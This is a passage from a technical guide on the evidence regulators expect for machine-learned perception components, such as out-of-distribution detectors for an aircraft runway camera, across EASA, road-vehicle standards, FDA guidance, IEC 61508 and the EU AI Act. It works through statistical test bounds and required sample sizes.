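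The recording objectives don't quite cover what a field audit needs. Under MOC EXP-09-2, the recorded data must be sufficient to detect deviations from expected behaviour and to reconstruct the inputs and outputs around them. The audit needs a random sample of unflagged images, which would be missing if an applicant tried to meet this requirement by storing images only when the detector raises an alarm. The recorder can be separate from the AI system, and EASA often prefers this.

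### Tests outside the distribution, and bounds on new data

For ordinary software, aviation authorities rely on a strict development process to keep errors rare and don't ask for a failure probability. For machine-learned components, EASA asks for both such a process and performance measurements from which engineers can estimate how likely each type of failure is. Where the safety assessment needs numbers, the estimate must be conservative (MOC-SA-01-7), so applicants should use the upper confidence bounds on the failure rates from the tests instead of the observed rates.

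EASA's objective LM-13 covers the robustness of the trained model, and IMP-10 covers the robustness of the version that runs on the aircraft. Both call for tests with edge cases inside the ODD, such as snow and fog, and with out-of-distribution cases. The shift catalogue satisfies both objectives if the developers rerun its tests on the aircraft's hardware. EASA doesn't specify which shifts to test or how many cases each one needs. A supplier could meet the wording with a few noisy images, so a reviewer should ask how the testers compiled their list of shifts.

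Objective LM-04 requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds", limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than it did in development. EASA gives a formula from statistical learning theory. With n training examples, and with probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap is less than

√[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

where d, the VC dimension, measures how many different patterns this type of model can fit. Suppose d is one million, which is low for a modern neural network. Keeping the gap below five percentage points would take about 3.5 billion independent training images, and the runway network had 6,410. EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too loose for large models unless the training set is unreasonably large.

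It therefore allows bounds calculated from the test set, which do not depend on the size of the model. By Hoeffding's inequality, 600 independent test images are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most five percentage points above the measured one. The Clopper–Pearson bounds described earlier are also calculated from the test set. The application should say that the detector's bounds on missed detections cover only the listed shifts.

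These bounds need a fresh test set. EASA notes that developers may need a new, independent test set if they change the data or the model after a disappointing test. Cima and colleagues allow developers to test several models on one set, but only under careful control. The log of every test run, described earlier, is the evidence of that control.

### Road vehicles

Road standards put more weight on unknown conditions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough, such as when a camera misses a pedestrian in low sun. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to find the unknown hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, using targets they must justify themselves. The shift catalogue covers known hazards, while in-service audits and a bound on the unseen share of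 drives address the unknown ones.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance specific to AI. It treats nearly identical frames in training and test data as a lack of independence, which is more useful to a reviewer than EASA's rule about shared data points. UL 4600 calls for a safety case and lists topics it should cover, but the developer sets the pass marks. ISO's newer *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) covers design, verification and validation. All four are voluntary unless a law, an authority or a contract requires them.

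Governments set the binding rules. In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, has published guidance on it, with appendices on generating scenarios and safety targets. These targets apply to the whole vehicle, so developers must still work out how many missed detections they can allow, as in the stop-sign example.

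The United Nations is preparing a global regulation on automated driving. The responsible working party has approved an amended draft, according to the register that lists CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025), an industry note on the use of artificial intelligence. Such a regulation takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, asked for comments on the proposal, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry group, replied in February.

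### Medical and industrial systems

In the United States, a company generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling an AI-enabled medical device. The FDA's guidance on how to get authorisation is not binding, so a company may propose another approach. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that companies describe their data, test on data kept separate from development, and show that the data represents the intended patients and equipment. It also recommends planning how to monitor performance after release.

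A hospital scanner that is missing from the training data poses the same problem as an unfamiliar runway. Gutbrod and colleagues held out every scan from one scanner model, which directly tests whether a detector flags scans from an unfamiliar scanner. The number of test cases is usually the number of patients or scanners, not images. False alarms need a limit here too, because repeating a CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation.

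US law also lets a company describe in its application the changes it plans to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Recalibrating a detector for a new scanner could be one such change, if the plan states how many patients the new calibration will use and which results would stop the release.

For industrial control systems, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 comes closest to giving a number. It sets safety integrity levels, each with a maximum probability of failure, and includes the statistical test used earlier for audits. For a system that has to act only occasionally, the limits lead to these numbers of tests without a failure, at 95% confidence:

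| Safety integrity level | Failure probability must be below | Tests without a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The tests must represent the demands the system will meet in use, so tests of an OOD detector support a level only for the conditions they sample. exida (2025), a company that assesses functional safety, lists confirming that there is "enough" training data as one of the new challenges AI brings to its work.

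### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across industries and is binding. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires relevant and sufficiently representative data, and Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative." It entered into force in August 2024, but the European Union has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, July 2026).

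Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A company applying to certify the runway camera should therefore expect to meet those requirements through EASA's rules.

### How applicants and authorities agree on a number

Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA sets objectives but no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting them. In practice, the applicant proposes a method and a number, and the authority accepts or challenges them. Under EASA's objective DA-01, the applicant describes its learning assurance process, and the suggested plan includes the proposed means of compliance. It is best to settle the numbers when writing the plan, because collecting more data after a failed review can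 take another flying season.

For the runway camera, the plan might state with 95% confidence that the detector will miss at most 1% of foggy approaches, based on 299 independent cases without a miss. EASA could question each part of this. Raising the confidence to 99% would increase the number of cases to 459. Counting each airport as a single case would have a much larger effect. An airline that serves 40 airports could then claim only that the miss rate is at most 7.2%, however many foggy days it recorded at each. The applicant would have to show that different days at one airport are nearly independent, or accept the weaker claim and rely more on another safeguard.

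Other safeguards on the aircraft can reduce how much test data the detector needs. For large aeroplanes, EASA's guidance allows a "major" failure, the most severe kind usually assigned to level C, about once in 100,000 flight hours. If each flight lasts two hours and has one approach, that is one failure in 50,000 approaches. To show this by testing alone, the applicant would need about 150,000 independent approaches without a failure. If an independent instrument catches 99% of wrong positions, the camera and its detector may let through one wrong position in 500 approaches, and 1,497 approaches without one are enough. The applicant then has to justify the 99% figure and show that the instrument doesn't fail on the same approaches as the camera.

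EASA asks for evidence in proportion to the risk and to how heavily people rely on the system. It suggests that an AI tool an organisation uses in its work may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently check its output. A detector that only helps developers find gaps in their data might meet this condition if they check every image it flags and do not treat the unflagged images as safe. EASA also advises authorities to hold early, non-binding technical discussions with applicants to avoid surprises late in certification.

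The evidence from the earlier steps can serve several authorities at once. The table shows where each item fits.

| Evidence | EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Road standards | FDA guidance | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ODD coverage report | DA-03, DA-04, DM-01, DM-07 | Coverage of known scenarios | Match between the data and the intended patients and equipment | Article 10, data |
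| Calibration record | DA-02, EXP-05 | Limit on hazards caused by false alarms | Reasons for the chosen threshold | Article 15, accuracy |
| Shift catalogue | MOC-SA-01-3, LM-13, IMP-10 | Known hazardous scenarios | Tests on other sites and equipment | Article 9, foreseeable risks, and Article 15, robustness |
| Test bounds | LM-04, LM-14, MOC-SA-01-7 | The developer's own safety targets | Performance with confidence intervals | Article 15, accuracy |
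| Field audit plan | EXP-08, EXP-09 | Search for unknown hazardous scenarios | Monitoring after release | Article 72, monitoring after release |
| **Is the text binding?** | Only where EASA applies it to a project | Only where a law, authority or contract requires it | No, but authorisation is | Yes, with high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| **Does it give a number for sufficient data?** | No | No | No | No |
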